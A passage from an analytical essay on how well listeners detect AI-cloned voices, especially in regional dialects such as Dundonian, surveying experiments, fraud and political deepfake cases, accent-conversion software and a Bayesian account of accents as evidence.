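The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If a listener cannot tell the voices apart, H equals F and d' is 0. An unbiased listener with a d' of 1 gets about 69% of answers right, and one with a d' of 2 gets about 84%. A negative c means the listener leans towards answering "human", and a positive c means the listener leans towards "AI".

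Suppose a woman in Dundee takes the same listening test before and after reading an article about voice cloning. The numbers are invented.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Before the article, z(H) is 1.036 and z(F) is 0.253. The difference is 0.78, and half the sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.64. Her ability to tell AI voices from human ones is practically the same after the article, but she answers differently when she is unsure. If half the voices in the test were AI, her accuracy would still rise from 62.5% to 65.5%, so someone who looked only at accuracy might think she had become better at telling them apart.

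Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls she gets use AI voices. After the article, she would believe about four of them instead of six, but she would also suspect about 300 real callers instead of 150.

### How often people are right about a voice

In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 experiments in which people tried to tell real voices from synthetic ones (deepfakes). In many of the experiments, people were right 60% to 80% of the time, but some results were far worse. When researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew, the participants recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. For recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech, one experiment found a rate of 16%. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that put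 average accuracy for audio at 62%. Goodman and colleagues found that listeners could spot a person faking an accent about as often.

Results depend a lot on the software, which averages like these don't show. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, mixed 40 recordings of human speakers with 40 AI voices made with ElevenLabs. One group of 50 British listeners heard new AI voices designed to match the speakers' sex and accent. Another 50 heard clones of the speakers, each made from about four minutes of recordings.

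| AI voices in the mix | Human voices called human | AI voices called human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New voices | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | −0.38 |
| Clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |

The last two columns average each listener's own scores, so they differ slightly from what the percentages would give. Listeners could tell the new voices from human ones fairly well but could hardly tell the clones from human ones. In both groups, they tended to answer "human".

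Listeners judged 81% of the human recordings to be human when the other voices sounded artificial, which made the real people sound very real by comparison. A second group heard the same recordings alongside good clones and judged only 62% to be human, apparently because the clones made them doubt every voice. A third group heard all three kinds of voice and judged 72% of the human recordings to be human.

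Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from all the recordings, human and synthetic, which took away some of the cues people listen for. Participants in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise when they explained how they had told real voices from AI ones. Everyone in that experiment correctly identified six recordings, all of real people, with audible noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". When participants judged whether two recordings came from the same person, accent was one of the two things they mentioned most. They seem to use accent more to work out who is speaking than to work out whether the voice is real.

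In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, British listeners rated voices with British accents as more real than voices with American accents, and more often called them human. This effect did not differ systematically between human and AI voices, so a familiar accent probably made listeners more inclined to call any voice human without making them much better at telling the two apart. However, all the British voices had standard southern accents, which machines have been using for years.

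### Two varieties of Scottish speech

Many people in Dundee, Scotland, move between Dundonian Scots, the local dialect, and Scottish Standard English. Kirk (2025), in *Eh? Aye!*, tested whether listeners are better at spotting AI voices in one than in the other. According to Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects*, the experiments used six everyday phrases in both varieties, such as "The dog had five puppies" and "The doag had fev puppies". Kirk recorded men saying them naturally, then used software to give each speaker a new AI voice. Listeners judged whether each recording was human or AI.

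The 100 listeners in the first experiment were mostly Scottish. They did better than chance at telling human voices from altered ones, and did not do significantly better or worse in Dundonian than in Scottish Standard English. But they were biased towards answering "human", mainly for the Dundonian recordings, so the dialect made them readier to believe the altered voices.

A second experiment tested 100 people from southern and eastern England. They were worse than the Scottish group at telling human voices from synthetic ones, and their bias towards answering "human" was more even across the two varieties. Abertay University reports average scores of 57% for the Scottish listeners and 52% for the English ones, against 50% for guessing. The university describes these as rates for recognising genuine voices, but they are more likely to be overall accuracy, because people biased towards "human"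 should call well over half of the genuine voices human.

Kirk made the AI voices by converting recordings of real dialect speakers, so the experiments do not show that software can generate Dundonian from typed text. In an interview with a trade magazine, Kirk suggested that scams using local-sounding voices could reach many more people than clones of particular people, because nobody has to collect recordings of each victim's relatives. That seems right for recorded messages, since a fraudster could process an opening line once and play it to thousands of people. For live calls, the fraudster would need either a Dundonian speaker or text-to-speech software that can speak the dialect convincingly.

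The materials also covered only one dialect, six phrases and male speakers. A few seconds of speech containing a strongly local vowel may give an unusually strong impression of a local man. A ten-minute call would give the listener more time to notice something odd about the voice, and a fraudster more time to make a mistake.

### Warnings and information

Kirk's explanation is that people do not expect technology to speak as they do. Scots have years of experience with machines that could not understand them, let alone sound like them, so they assume a voice that says "doag" belongs to a person. In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, Kirk (2026) calls this expectation MINDSET, short for Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology. If the explanation is correct, changing the expectation should change whether listeners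 judge a voice to be human.

Kirk ran two further experiments, each with 150 Scottish participants who read a short message before sorting voices into human and AI. The first experiment used two messages about what AI can do, one positive and one negative. The message that AI can produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects significantly reduced the number of "human" answers. In the second experiment, one message warned of the risk of deception by AI voices, and another combined this warning with the information about dialects. The combined message had a measurable effect, but the warning alone did not.

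The warning may have failed because it didn't change how listeners expect a machine voice to sound. Listeners who expect AI voices to be stilted and American would still mistake a synthetic Dundee voice for a human one, however vigilant they are. The warning may also have had a small effect that the experiment missed, since the 150 participants were divided among several groups.

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) supports the idea that warnings do little. In the experiment, 47 people marked any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Some had read that a malicious actor was targeting the users of a social media platform, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Neither this framing nor a label vouching for the recording's source had an overall effect on their accuracy. Participants marked less than half of the fully synthetic speech. Yet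 they rated synthetic and real speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical the voice sounded. They seem to have heard a difference without concluding that the voice was synthetic, as people might if they assume by default that a voice is human.

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that Kirk's messages did not make participants better at telling human voices from AI ones, but did make them less likely to take Scottish-sounding AI voices for real people. In signal detection terms, their caution about judging a voice human (c) rose, while their ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart (d') did not change.

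Quinn reports that the messages roughly doubled how often people recognised the synthetic voices. If people's sensitivity (d') did not improve, they must also have mistaken more real voices for AI. Suppose d' is 0.35, about what a score of 57% implies, and a message raises the share of AI voices that people recognise from 30% to 60%. The share of real voices they believe then falls from 81% to 54%. Kirk accepts this trade-off, because a customer who mistakes a genuine call from the bank for an AI voice loses a little time, while one who mistakes an AI voice for the bank can lose her savings. But hanging up on a real relative in trouble does more harm than hanging up on the bank, and the 2026 experiments did not measure what people do after deciding that a voice is AI.

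Training listeners to detect synthetic speech has been less successful. In a large online experiment that Sun and colleagues review, listeners caught about 73% of deepfakes in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

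### Growing doubt about real recordings

Müller and Choong's experiment suggests that people are becoming more cautious without any message from a psychologist. In their online game, anyone could listen to recordings in English and call each one real or fake. Half were real. The game used fakes from the most easily detected systems less often, and it gave the right answer after every round. A 2021 version of the game provides a baseline.

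| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthetic speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Real recordings judged real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fakes judged fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| d' | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech, and that they increasingly distrust authentic recordings. The last two rows, which are calculated from the percentages above them, support only the second conclusion. Players went from having no bias to leaning slightly towards "fake", but their sensitivity also fell. If their sensitivity had stayed at its 2021 level and only their bias had changed, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026, rather than 71%. The share they caught barely changed because better fakes lowered it while players' greater wariness raised it.

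The detection rate also varied with the type of software. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which a fraudster is most likely to use. They caught 65.9% of the fakes from systems built like language models and about 75% of those from an older type of system.

Attitudes to real speech may have changed less than the percentages suggest, because the real recordings differed between the two years. The 2026 game drew them from three collections, and recordings with more noise or flatter delivery would sound less real to people whatever their attitude. Better AI voices may also have contributed, since Lavan and colleagues found that listeners doubted the same human recordings more when the AI voices alongside them were better. Some of the fall may therefore be a reaction to the game that players would not carry over to a telephone call. The players also chose to play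 a game about deepfakes, and they leaned young.

Practice with immediate feedback helped. Accuracy was 67% over players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20 rounds. Part of that rise could come from weaker players giving up sooner. People on the telephone don't get such feedback. They may later find out that they were right to suspect a caller, but if they have a pleasant chat with a synthetic voice and lose nothing by it, they never learn that it was synthetic.

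### Reading a scam aloud

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, because sentences about rainbows or puppies give a listener no reason to be suspicious. The four scripts, each 10 to 15 seconds long, were about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Two American men and two commercial AI voices read each script in a calm and an urgent tone, which made 16 clips. The human and AI versions contained the same "uh" and "um". Twenty-two Americans labelled each clip human, AI or unsure.

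Listeners gave the right answer 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues counted every "unsure" as a mistake, so it is unfair to compare this figure with 50%, as they do when they describe it as worse than guessing. Their estimate of sensitivity, or how well listeners could tell AI clips from human ones, is more informative. It was close to zero, with a mild lean towards answering "human". The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. People who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

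Listeners explained their answers by pointing to pauses, filler words and emotion, which the researchers had deliberately put into the AI clips. They also took smooth, clear or flat speech as a sign of a machine, although some of the flat speech came from the human readers. The human clips may have sounded unusually artificial because they came from only two speakers, who were reading a script with "um" written into it. A real scammer who has made the same call many times might sound more natural or more mechanical.

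Some participants ignored the voice and labelled the bank clips AI because, they reasoned, banks use automated systems. Kirk found the same kind of expectation in Dundee, but here it works against the speaker. If both expectations hold, listeners will doubt a genuine employee reading the bank's script in a standard accent but not a processed voice saying "doag". Nobody has yet played people scam scripts in dialect, so it is unclear whether a suspicious request would cancel the advantage of a local voice.

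Real calls also catch people while they are doing something else. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting fakes. They did better when they watched related news footage as they listened. But they knew they were listening for fakes, and the distraction was light compared with a crying child or a customer at the counter.

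### Will the dialect bias fade?

If the bias comes from never having heard a machine speak the dialect, it should weaken as people hear one. Synthetic regional voices are spreading. In July 2025 BBC News reported on a new AI voice tool trained to copy British regional accents, in a story reprinted in ISPR's *Promise and peril of presence* (2025). Kirk's participants changed their answers after reading a short message, which suggests the expectation is not firmly held. Hearing a satnav or a bank's phone menu speak Dundonian every day would presumably change it more than the message did.

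The English listeners complicate this account. They can hardly have heard machines speak Dundonian more often than people in Scotland had, so if the dialect's rarity in technology were the whole cause, they too should have called the Dundonian voices human more readily than the standard ones. Instead, their bias was more even across the two kinds of voice. It seems to matter that the dialect is the listener's own, and Kirk also says that people do not expect technology to speak like *them*. But a familiar voice from one's own community may just sound more like a person, or the English listeners may have found Dundonian strange and attributed some of that strangeness to software.

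If the bias comes from an expectation about technology, it will change as the technology does. If people hear their own community as more human, the bias could persist even after synthetic voices in their dialect become common. Lavan and colleagues' finding that British listeners judge British accents to be more human than American ones seems to support the second explanation, because machines have spoken standard southern English for a long time, but it is not conclusive. Machines have spoken American English even more, and Kirk describes a stereotype that AI sounds "robotic, American, and quite stilted", which British listeners may have been applying.

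Even if the bias fades, it will not fade everywhere at once. Developers start with dialects that have many speakers and recordings, so people in Glasgow will probably hear synthetic voices in their own dialect before people in an Aberdeenshire fishing town do. Listeners whose dialects have been left out longest will be the least prepared when software can imitate those dialects well. Until then they have some protection, because native speakers can hear the mistakes in a poor imitation.

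A local voice would still affect trust if listeners lost their bias toward believing that dialect voices are real. Liu and colleagues found that Yorkshire voices seemed the most trustworthy even to people who knew that every voice was AI. Losing the bias would also not make listeners better at telling real voices from fake ones. If people in Dundee come to doubt dialect voices as readily as Müller and Choong's players doubt recordings in general, they will believe fewer real Dundonians as well as fewer fake ones.

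The simplest test would be to play Kirk's original recordings to new listeners in Dundee every few years. Because the recordings stay the same, any rise in c would show that listeners' expectations had changed. Comparing listeners who use dialect technology at home with those who do not would help show whether the technology had caused the change. China may be the better place to look now, since commercial systems there already speak some 20 regional varieties. The native speakers who rated those voices knew they were listening to software, so their scores cannot show whether speakers of Sichuanese or Cantonese still assume that a voice in their own dialect is human.

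## Recorded uses in fraud, politics and call centres

Kirk's volunteers in Dundee lost nothing when they mistook a synthetic voice for a neighbour's. But swindlers profited from the same kind of trust long before software could speak any dialect, and many did not need to imitate anyone because they belonged to the group they defrauded.

### Affinity fraud

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, calls this affinity fraud. Its *Investor Alert* describes it as an investment scam that preys on members of an identifiable group, such as a church, an immigrant community or the military. Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The early investors sincerely tell their friends that the investment works. Promoters often recruit a respected leader of the group, who may not know it is a fraud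 and may lose money too. Victims often try to settle the matter within the group instead of going to the authorities, so official records probably miss many cases.

A property developer in Miami raised $135 million from more than 400 investors, most of them from South Florida's Cuban exile community. He paid existing investors with new investors' money and pledged the same property to several people as security. In Los Angeles, the SEC stopped a $7.5 million scheme aimed at the city's Persian-Jewish community. The promoter belonged to that community, so checking whether he was a member would not have exposed the fraud, as with the con man from Gateshead.

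Affinity fraud is good evidence that people trust members of their own group with large sums, but weaker evidence that speech earns that trust, because the investors could also go by mutual friends and often a shared place of worship. The North Dakota Securities Department (2023) notes that some swindlers join a group and pretend to share its traits or beliefs. This takes time, whereas a swindler on the telephone has a few minutes and little besides a voice to win trust with.

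### Callers who train in dialect

In June 2026 police in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, described phone fraudsters who used local dialects to trap victims. Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraudsters Use Local Dialects to Trap Victims* reports that a caller with a familiar local accent threatened to cut off a retired government employee's electricity over an unpaid bill. The man gave the caller a one-time passcode and lost 150,000 rupees. Police traced the call to West Bengal, hundreds of miles to the east. A local trader also lost money to a caller who talked like a local, and investigators traced that number to Rajasthan.

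After a raid in the state of Jharkhand, suspects told police that they had received formal training in regional Hindi dialects, including practice calls. Kumar (2026), in *Local dialects become new weapon in cyber fraud*, adds that the callers study local slang. Callers who pose as officials and threaten victims with arrest use formal, authoritative language, while those calling about an electricity bill or a job offer sound local. These two styles seem to match the distinction in sociolinguistics between status and solidarity.

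A gang that trains a caller to fake an accent can use it on hundreds of people, so the training may be worthwhile for a whole district even if it wouldn't be for one victim. A short call about a bill also requires far less dialect than a conversation with a neighbour. It is hard to say how good the accents were, since the accounts come from police and victims, not recordings. Neither newspaper account mentions AI.

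### Official figures on cloned voices

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims of all online crime reported. Complaints of all kinds averaged almost 3,000 a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), so roughly one in fifty involved AI. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

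Cloned voices of relatives account for very little of these losses. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the figures, puts losses from "distress scams", in which a relative's cloned voice is used to beg for money, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI total. That doesn't cover all losses from voice cloning, because criminals also use it in other schemes, such as fake investment endorsements. It is also unclear how accurate the figure is. Victims who don't suspect a machine will report an ordinary scam. Others who have heard of voice cloning may blame it for a human mimic's call, and nobody can check unless the call was recorded.

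Britain's main fraud figures come from the banks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) sorts scams into eight categories by the story the criminal told, and none is for cloned voices. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, of which £576 million came from scams in which victims made the payment themselves, up 19% in a year. But losses from impersonation scams, where cloning should help most, fell to the lowest level since comparable records began in 2020.

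Other figures in the same report also suggest that the telephone is becoming less profitable for fraudsters. Scams that began by phone or text accounted for 45% of losses in 2022 and 28% in 2025. Part of that fall occurred only because the share of losses that banks could not trace to an origin rose from 4% to 24%. Without those losses, the share fell from about 47% to 37%. Losses from telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into somebody's account by phone, halved to £7.9 million. UK Finance attributes this partly to software that recognises customers by voice, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. Better checks by banks could be hiding a rise in calls using cloned voices, but so far the British figures show no sign of one.

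### Cloned relatives, and no proven dialect case

The closest case to a documented fraud in which a machine spoke a minority language took place in Hyderabad, in southern India, in November 2023 (date from Lokmat Times 2023). A 59-year-old woman got a late-night call from a man who sounded like her nephew in Canada. He said he had been in an accident and was about to go to jail, and asked her to keep the call secret. She sent about 140,000 rupees. IndiaAI, a government website citing the Times of India, quotes her as saying that he "spoke exactly in the Punjabi we speak at home with all the nuances".

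If software did that, it reproduced a family's way of speaking in a language that is uncommon in Hyderabad. But neither account mentions a recording or a technical analysis, and the caller could have been any of the well over 100 million people who speak Punjabi. The woman was frightened and already believed she was talking to her nephew, so she may have imagined some of the nuances.

Huanqiu's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* (2025) describes a Chinese court case in which three grandmothers in Huangshi, Hubei province, each took a call in April 2025 from a "grandson" in trouble. The headline blames AI voice imitation. All three women said the voice was their grandson's. Each gave 20,000 yuan in cash to the same man, who came to her door. In one case, he called the "grandson" again so that the woman could hear him herself. The court sentenced the man who collected the cash to two years and one month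 in prison.

He was only the collector, and his conviction does not establish how the voices were produced. *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026) reports that one of the women heard what sounded like her grandson crying on a landline. Crying and a poor line would help a human impostor as much as a clone. Neither account records whether the calls were in the local dialect.

The better-documented voice clones imitate a particular person, and the reports don't mention dialect. In January 2026 a schoolteacher in Indore lost nearly 100,000 rupees to a voice like her cousin's. Police said it could be Madhya Pradesh's first confirmed fraud of this type, according to NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI to Clone Cousin's Voice*. She had not spoken to the cousin for almost two years, so she was relying on an old memory of how he talked. In the United States, police told Cole (2026) that scammers had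 cloned the voice of a named sheriff (*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). Imitating that sheriff's voice helps only with people who know it, since any confident officer with the right accent would do for everyone else.

No well-documented fraud has yet involved a synthetic voice speaking a regional dialect. Abertay University has warned that scammers could adopt the dialect of an area they want to target, and Kirk has suggested that online banks could show customers a security prompt about this risk. The warning is based on how listeners behaved in experiments, not on an actual case. It is still reasonable, because the Bhopal callers show that using a local accent is profitable and Chinese systems show that software can produce one.

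### Politicians in languages they do not speak

Politicians have used the technique openly. In February 2020, the day before the Delhi state election, videos of Manoj Tiwari, the Delhi leader of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), spread on WhatsApp. The original was in Hindi. In altered versions, he attacked the city's chief minister in English and in Haryanvi, the speech of the neighbouring state of Haryana, from which many Delhi voters come. Tiwari is from further east and made his name singing in Bhojpuri.

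The Haryanvi voice was that of a human voice artist, hired to imitate Tiwari by a communications firm working with the party. The firm then used software to fit Tiwari's lip movements to the new words. The accent therefore depended on the artist's skill, and the software served to persuade viewers that Tiwari was speaking. The party said that it had shared the videos in 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. A group could then hold at most 256 members, so the groups had fewer than 1.5 million members in total, and the other viewers would have had to receive the videos through forwarding.

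Fact-checkers objected that viewers could not know the videos were fake, and that a friendly use of the technique would make hostile uses easier. A BJP social media organiser answered that the videos let the party approach voters whose language its candidate did not speak, and that people in the WhatsApp groups had liked them. The BJP won only 8 of the 70 seats, but the effect of one video can't be determined from an election result.

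In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters that the city had been sending residents recorded calls in a clone of his voice, in languages including Spanish, Yiddish, Mandarin, Cantonese and Haitian Creole. The calls advertised events such as job fairs and did not mention that software had produced them. Adams, who speaks only English, said people often stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

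Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, described the calls as deepfakes and said it was unethical to use public money to convince New Yorkers that their mayor spoke languages he did not. He agreed that the city should make announcements in those languages. Adams replied that he had a city to run and had to speak to people in languages they understood.

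Both men could have had what they asked for if the calls had used a hired Mandarin speaker or opened by saying that software had translated the mayor's words. Listeners would then not have thought that Adams had taken the trouble to learn Mandarin, as his own story about people in the street suggests some did. Those listeners were right about who was addressing them and had no reason to think he was Chinese, but they overestimated the effort he had made for them.

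### Russian accounts posing as Black Americans

Before the 2016 US presidential election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts under false American identities. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that the agency had targeted no group more than African Americans. One of its Facebook pages, Blacktivist, had about 360,000 likes, more than the verified Black Lives Matter page at the time.

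Deen Freelon and colleagues later analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets in *Black Trolls Matter*. Accounts posing as Black activists drew more engagement than those posing as conservatives or other liberals, and this pose predicted engagement better than any other factor in the study. Likes and retweets are not proof of trust, since people may have shared these tweets for their subject without thinking about who wrote them. Still, the agency drew this engagement without spoken accents, using names, photographs, causes and typed slang.

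Members of a community can recognise impostors by their misuse of its slang. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson noticed that Twitter users who claimed to be Black feminists and were campaigning to abolish Father's Day got African American English wrong. Hudson and other Black women collected the fake accounts under the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, and the accounts were traced to users of the message board 4chan.

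Russian operators later seem to have found a way around the language problem. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network of accounts about Black history and police violence that people in Ghana ran on behalf of individuals in Russia. A language model would now be cheaper than a Ghanaian office and would probably make fewer mistakes than the trolls of 2014. But it might not satisfy everyone, judging by how participants in Basoah and colleagues' study responded to GPT-4's African American English.

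### Changing call-centre workers' accents live

Call centres have long asked workers to change how they speak. Indian companies that served American customers trained staff in a "neutral" accent and often gave them Western names, using much the same drills as the Jharkhand gangs, though for legal work. Software can now change a worker's accent during the call, so the customer hears the same sentence a fraction of a second later in an accent closer to their own. The best-known supplier is Sanas, a Californian company that Stanford students founded in 2020. Its founders say they got the idea from a friend who took a call-centre job in Nicaragua and suffered abuse over his accent.

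Sanas has said its software made workers 31% easier to understand and raised customer satisfaction by 21%. Krisp, a competitor, claimed a 26% rise in sales conversions in early tests. Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre operators, invested in Sanas in 2025 and uses the software with staff in India. Thomas Mackenbrock, its deputy chief executive, said customers sometimes found Indian staff hard to understand, and that the software created more intimacy and shortened calls.

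Critics of accent-changing software accept that customers are often prejudiced and ask why the worker should be the one to change. In *Beyond the Front Yard* (2024), the applied linguists Payne, Austin and Clemons call the software's message dehumanising because it treats the speech of people who already speak English well as a fault to remove. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who once worked in an Indian call centre to study it, argued that the technology lets customers avoid recognising that they are dealing with a person to whom they have obligations. Marty Sarim, then president of Sanas, answered that accents are a problem only because they lead to bias and misunderstanding. The software may well spare workers some insults now, but it also gives customers no chance to get used to the accent, and unfamiliar accents become easier to follow with exposure.

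The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, opposes moving the jobs abroad. It supported a bill, introduced in the Senate in 2025, that would require call-centre workers to tell customers where they are at the start of a call. A worker in Manila would have to disclose her location even if she had a Midwestern accent.

None of the companies' figures measures trust. A customer may be satisfied because the call was short, and the companies have an interest in publishing their best results. Zhou and colleagues' raters trusted clones of non-native speakers more, but perhaps because the clones were more fluent, and live conversion leaves a worker's hesitations largely unchanged. Any gain in trust may also be small compared with the effect of solving the customer's problem. In Torre and colleagues' investment game, accent had a small effect compared with generosity.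 A call centre could test whether the software increases trust by turning it on for a random half of its calls and comparing how many customers in each half followed the advice they got.

### Advertising in a voice like the listener's own

An advertiser could go further and match a voice to the individual listener. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, describes a study which found that people are more easily persuaded by voices that resemble their own. Hyun and her colleagues began with the television programme *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money, and calculated how similar each entrepreneur's voice was to the investors'. According to InternetUA's *ШІ навчився точно відтворювати місцеві акценти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, they used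 14 seasons and found that investors more often backed entrepreneurs whose timbre resembled a panel member's.

They then examined more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They could not record the backers, so they measured how close each speaker's voice was to the average voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to most listeners. The campaigns with the most average voices did best. Neither result shows cause by itself, since an entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may resemble him in other ways. The team also ran experiments with AI voices that were similar, but not identical, to each participant's, and these were also more persuasive.

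They measured similarity in timbre, not accent, and the effect remained after they allowed for gender and pitch. One of Hyun's explanations is that a similar voice suggests a member of a safe in-group, which would make timbre a weak form of the signal that an accent gives. But strangers from opposite ends of a country can have similar timbres, just as sisters can, so timbre is much poorer evidence of shared community than the way someone pronounces a vowel.

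Hyun expects the effect to be weaker with celebrities, whom people recognise, and strongest when listeners have little else to judge by. An unexpected phone call fits that description. She also suspects that a voice too close to the listener's own would seem creepy, particularly if people learned that a company had matched it to them on purpose. Companies that offer voice search could in principle use customers' recordings to build such voices. Hyun says nobody outside these companies really knows what they do with the recordings, and she gives no example of a company that has used them to advertise.

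## What a familiar accent is still worth as evidence

A voice from the listener's own community persuades her because, until recently, only people from that community could easily produce one. Now that software can imitate voices, a familiar accent is weaker evidence that the speaker belongs to the community, but it is still evidence. Probability theory gives a way to work out how strong that evidence still is.

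### The odds with and without imitation software

Suppose a man rings a woman in Newcastle and says he lives in the next street. If four in five callers who say such things are telling the truth, the odds that he is local are 4 to 1 before she takes any notice of how he speaks. These are the prior odds. His accent changes them by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a genuine local has the accent divided by the probability that an impostor has it:

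posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a listener puts the chance that a man is local at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, before hearing him speak. If 90% of genuine locals and 2% of impostors have the local accent, hearing it multiplies those odds by 45, to 180 to 1, or a 99.4% chance that he is local. If software raises the impostor figure to 60%, the accent multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 6 to 1, or an 86% chance.

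Some locals don't have the accent, perhaps because they grew up elsewhere. The table covers 1,000 callers, 800 of them locals and 200 impostors.

| | 2% of impostors have the accent | 60% of impostors have it |
|---|---|---|
| Locals with the accent | 720 | 720 |
| Impostors with the accent | 4 | 120 |
| Chance that a caller with the accent is local | 99.4% | 86% |
| Locals without the accent | 80 | 80 |
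| Impostors without the accent | 196 | 80 |
| Chance that a caller without the accent is local | 29% | 50% |

Without the software, a missing accent cuts the chance that the caller is genuine from 80% to 29%. With the software, a missing accent still cuts the chance to 50%, while hearing the accent raises it by only six points. The woman therefore learns more from a missing accent than from a familiar one.

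The 2% depends on how many impostors attempt the accent and how many of those succeed. In the British experiments on fake accents, amateurs who had just heard a native speaker fooled many listeners for two seconds. A listener who accepted 62% of the genuine recordings and 38% of the fakes would get a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, hardly better than the ratio with software. So an accent has been strong evidence in ordinary life partly because few impostors try one, and partly because those who do have to keep it up for more than two seconds.

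The comparison so far only concerns whether the caller is local. The con man from Gateshead counts as a local in the table because his accent is real. If the woman wants to know whether the caller is her nephew, the impostors include every thief who grew up nearby. For those thieves the ratio is 1, so the accent doesn't help her tell them from him. If she wants to know whether the caller is human, she has to compare how often people and machines ring her with that accent, and she has probably never had such a call from a machine.

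### Ability, motive and the impostor figure

Software that can imitate an accent weakens the accent as evidence only if impostors use it. Suppose the software produces a convincing accent 90% of the time, and impostors without it manage one 2% of the time. If a share u of impostors use the software, the proportion of all impostors with a convincing accent is 0.9u + 0.02(1 − u).

If one impostor in ten uses the software, 10.8% of impostors sound local, and the likelihood ratio drops from 45 to about 8. That share reaches 60% when about two thirds use it, and if they all do, the ratio is 1 and the accent is no evidence of who is local. Most of the drop in the ratio therefore happens while few impostors use the software. When one in ten does, a caller with the accent is still 97% likely to be local, but about 22 of the 200 impostors now sound right, up from four.

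Nobody knows the value of u for any real dialect. No well-documented fraud has yet used a synthetic regional voice, which suggests that u is small, but victims who never suspect a synthetic voice don't report it. Gangs that train human callers in dialect, as in Jharkhand, also raise the impostor figure.

Philosophers have argued about whether the harm comes from the use of fakes or from the ability to make them. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, rejects both answers. Plenty of people could already doctor a photograph, and photographs still give us knowledge, so ability is not enough. Counting the harm only once fakes exist seems too lax, because a listener could easily have met one even if none had been made. Harris instead attributes the harm to the propensity for convincing and relevant fakes to turn up. This depends on motive as well as means, so the same software would do no harm in a society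 where nobody wanted to deceive.

On the propensity view, a local voice asking about a lost cat is better evidence than the same voice asking for a passcode, since hardly anyone has a reason to fake the first call. Harris expects fakes to threaten political knowledge more than knowledge of friends and family, because more people want to fake politicians. That holds for online video clips but fits telephone fraud poorly, since a relative in trouble is one of the standard stories there. The propensity view can still account for such fraud by considering the thief's motive.

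An impostor's ability to fake an accent also depends on the setting. A man at the front door has to speak in his own voice, so the impostor figure stays near 2% and the ratio near 45, unless he has learned the accent. A video call gives less protection than a conversation at the door, since the FBI warns that scammers now generate video for live chats in which they pose as executives or police officers.

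### Mimic snakes and the price of being fooled

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) makes a similar argument about video, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal is more probable when it is so than when it isn't. The amount of information depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio again. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that have the bright bands of venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, the bands give a predator less information about venom, though the coral snakes haven't changed. In the same way, a Geordie accent can lose value as evidence without any Geordie speaking differently.

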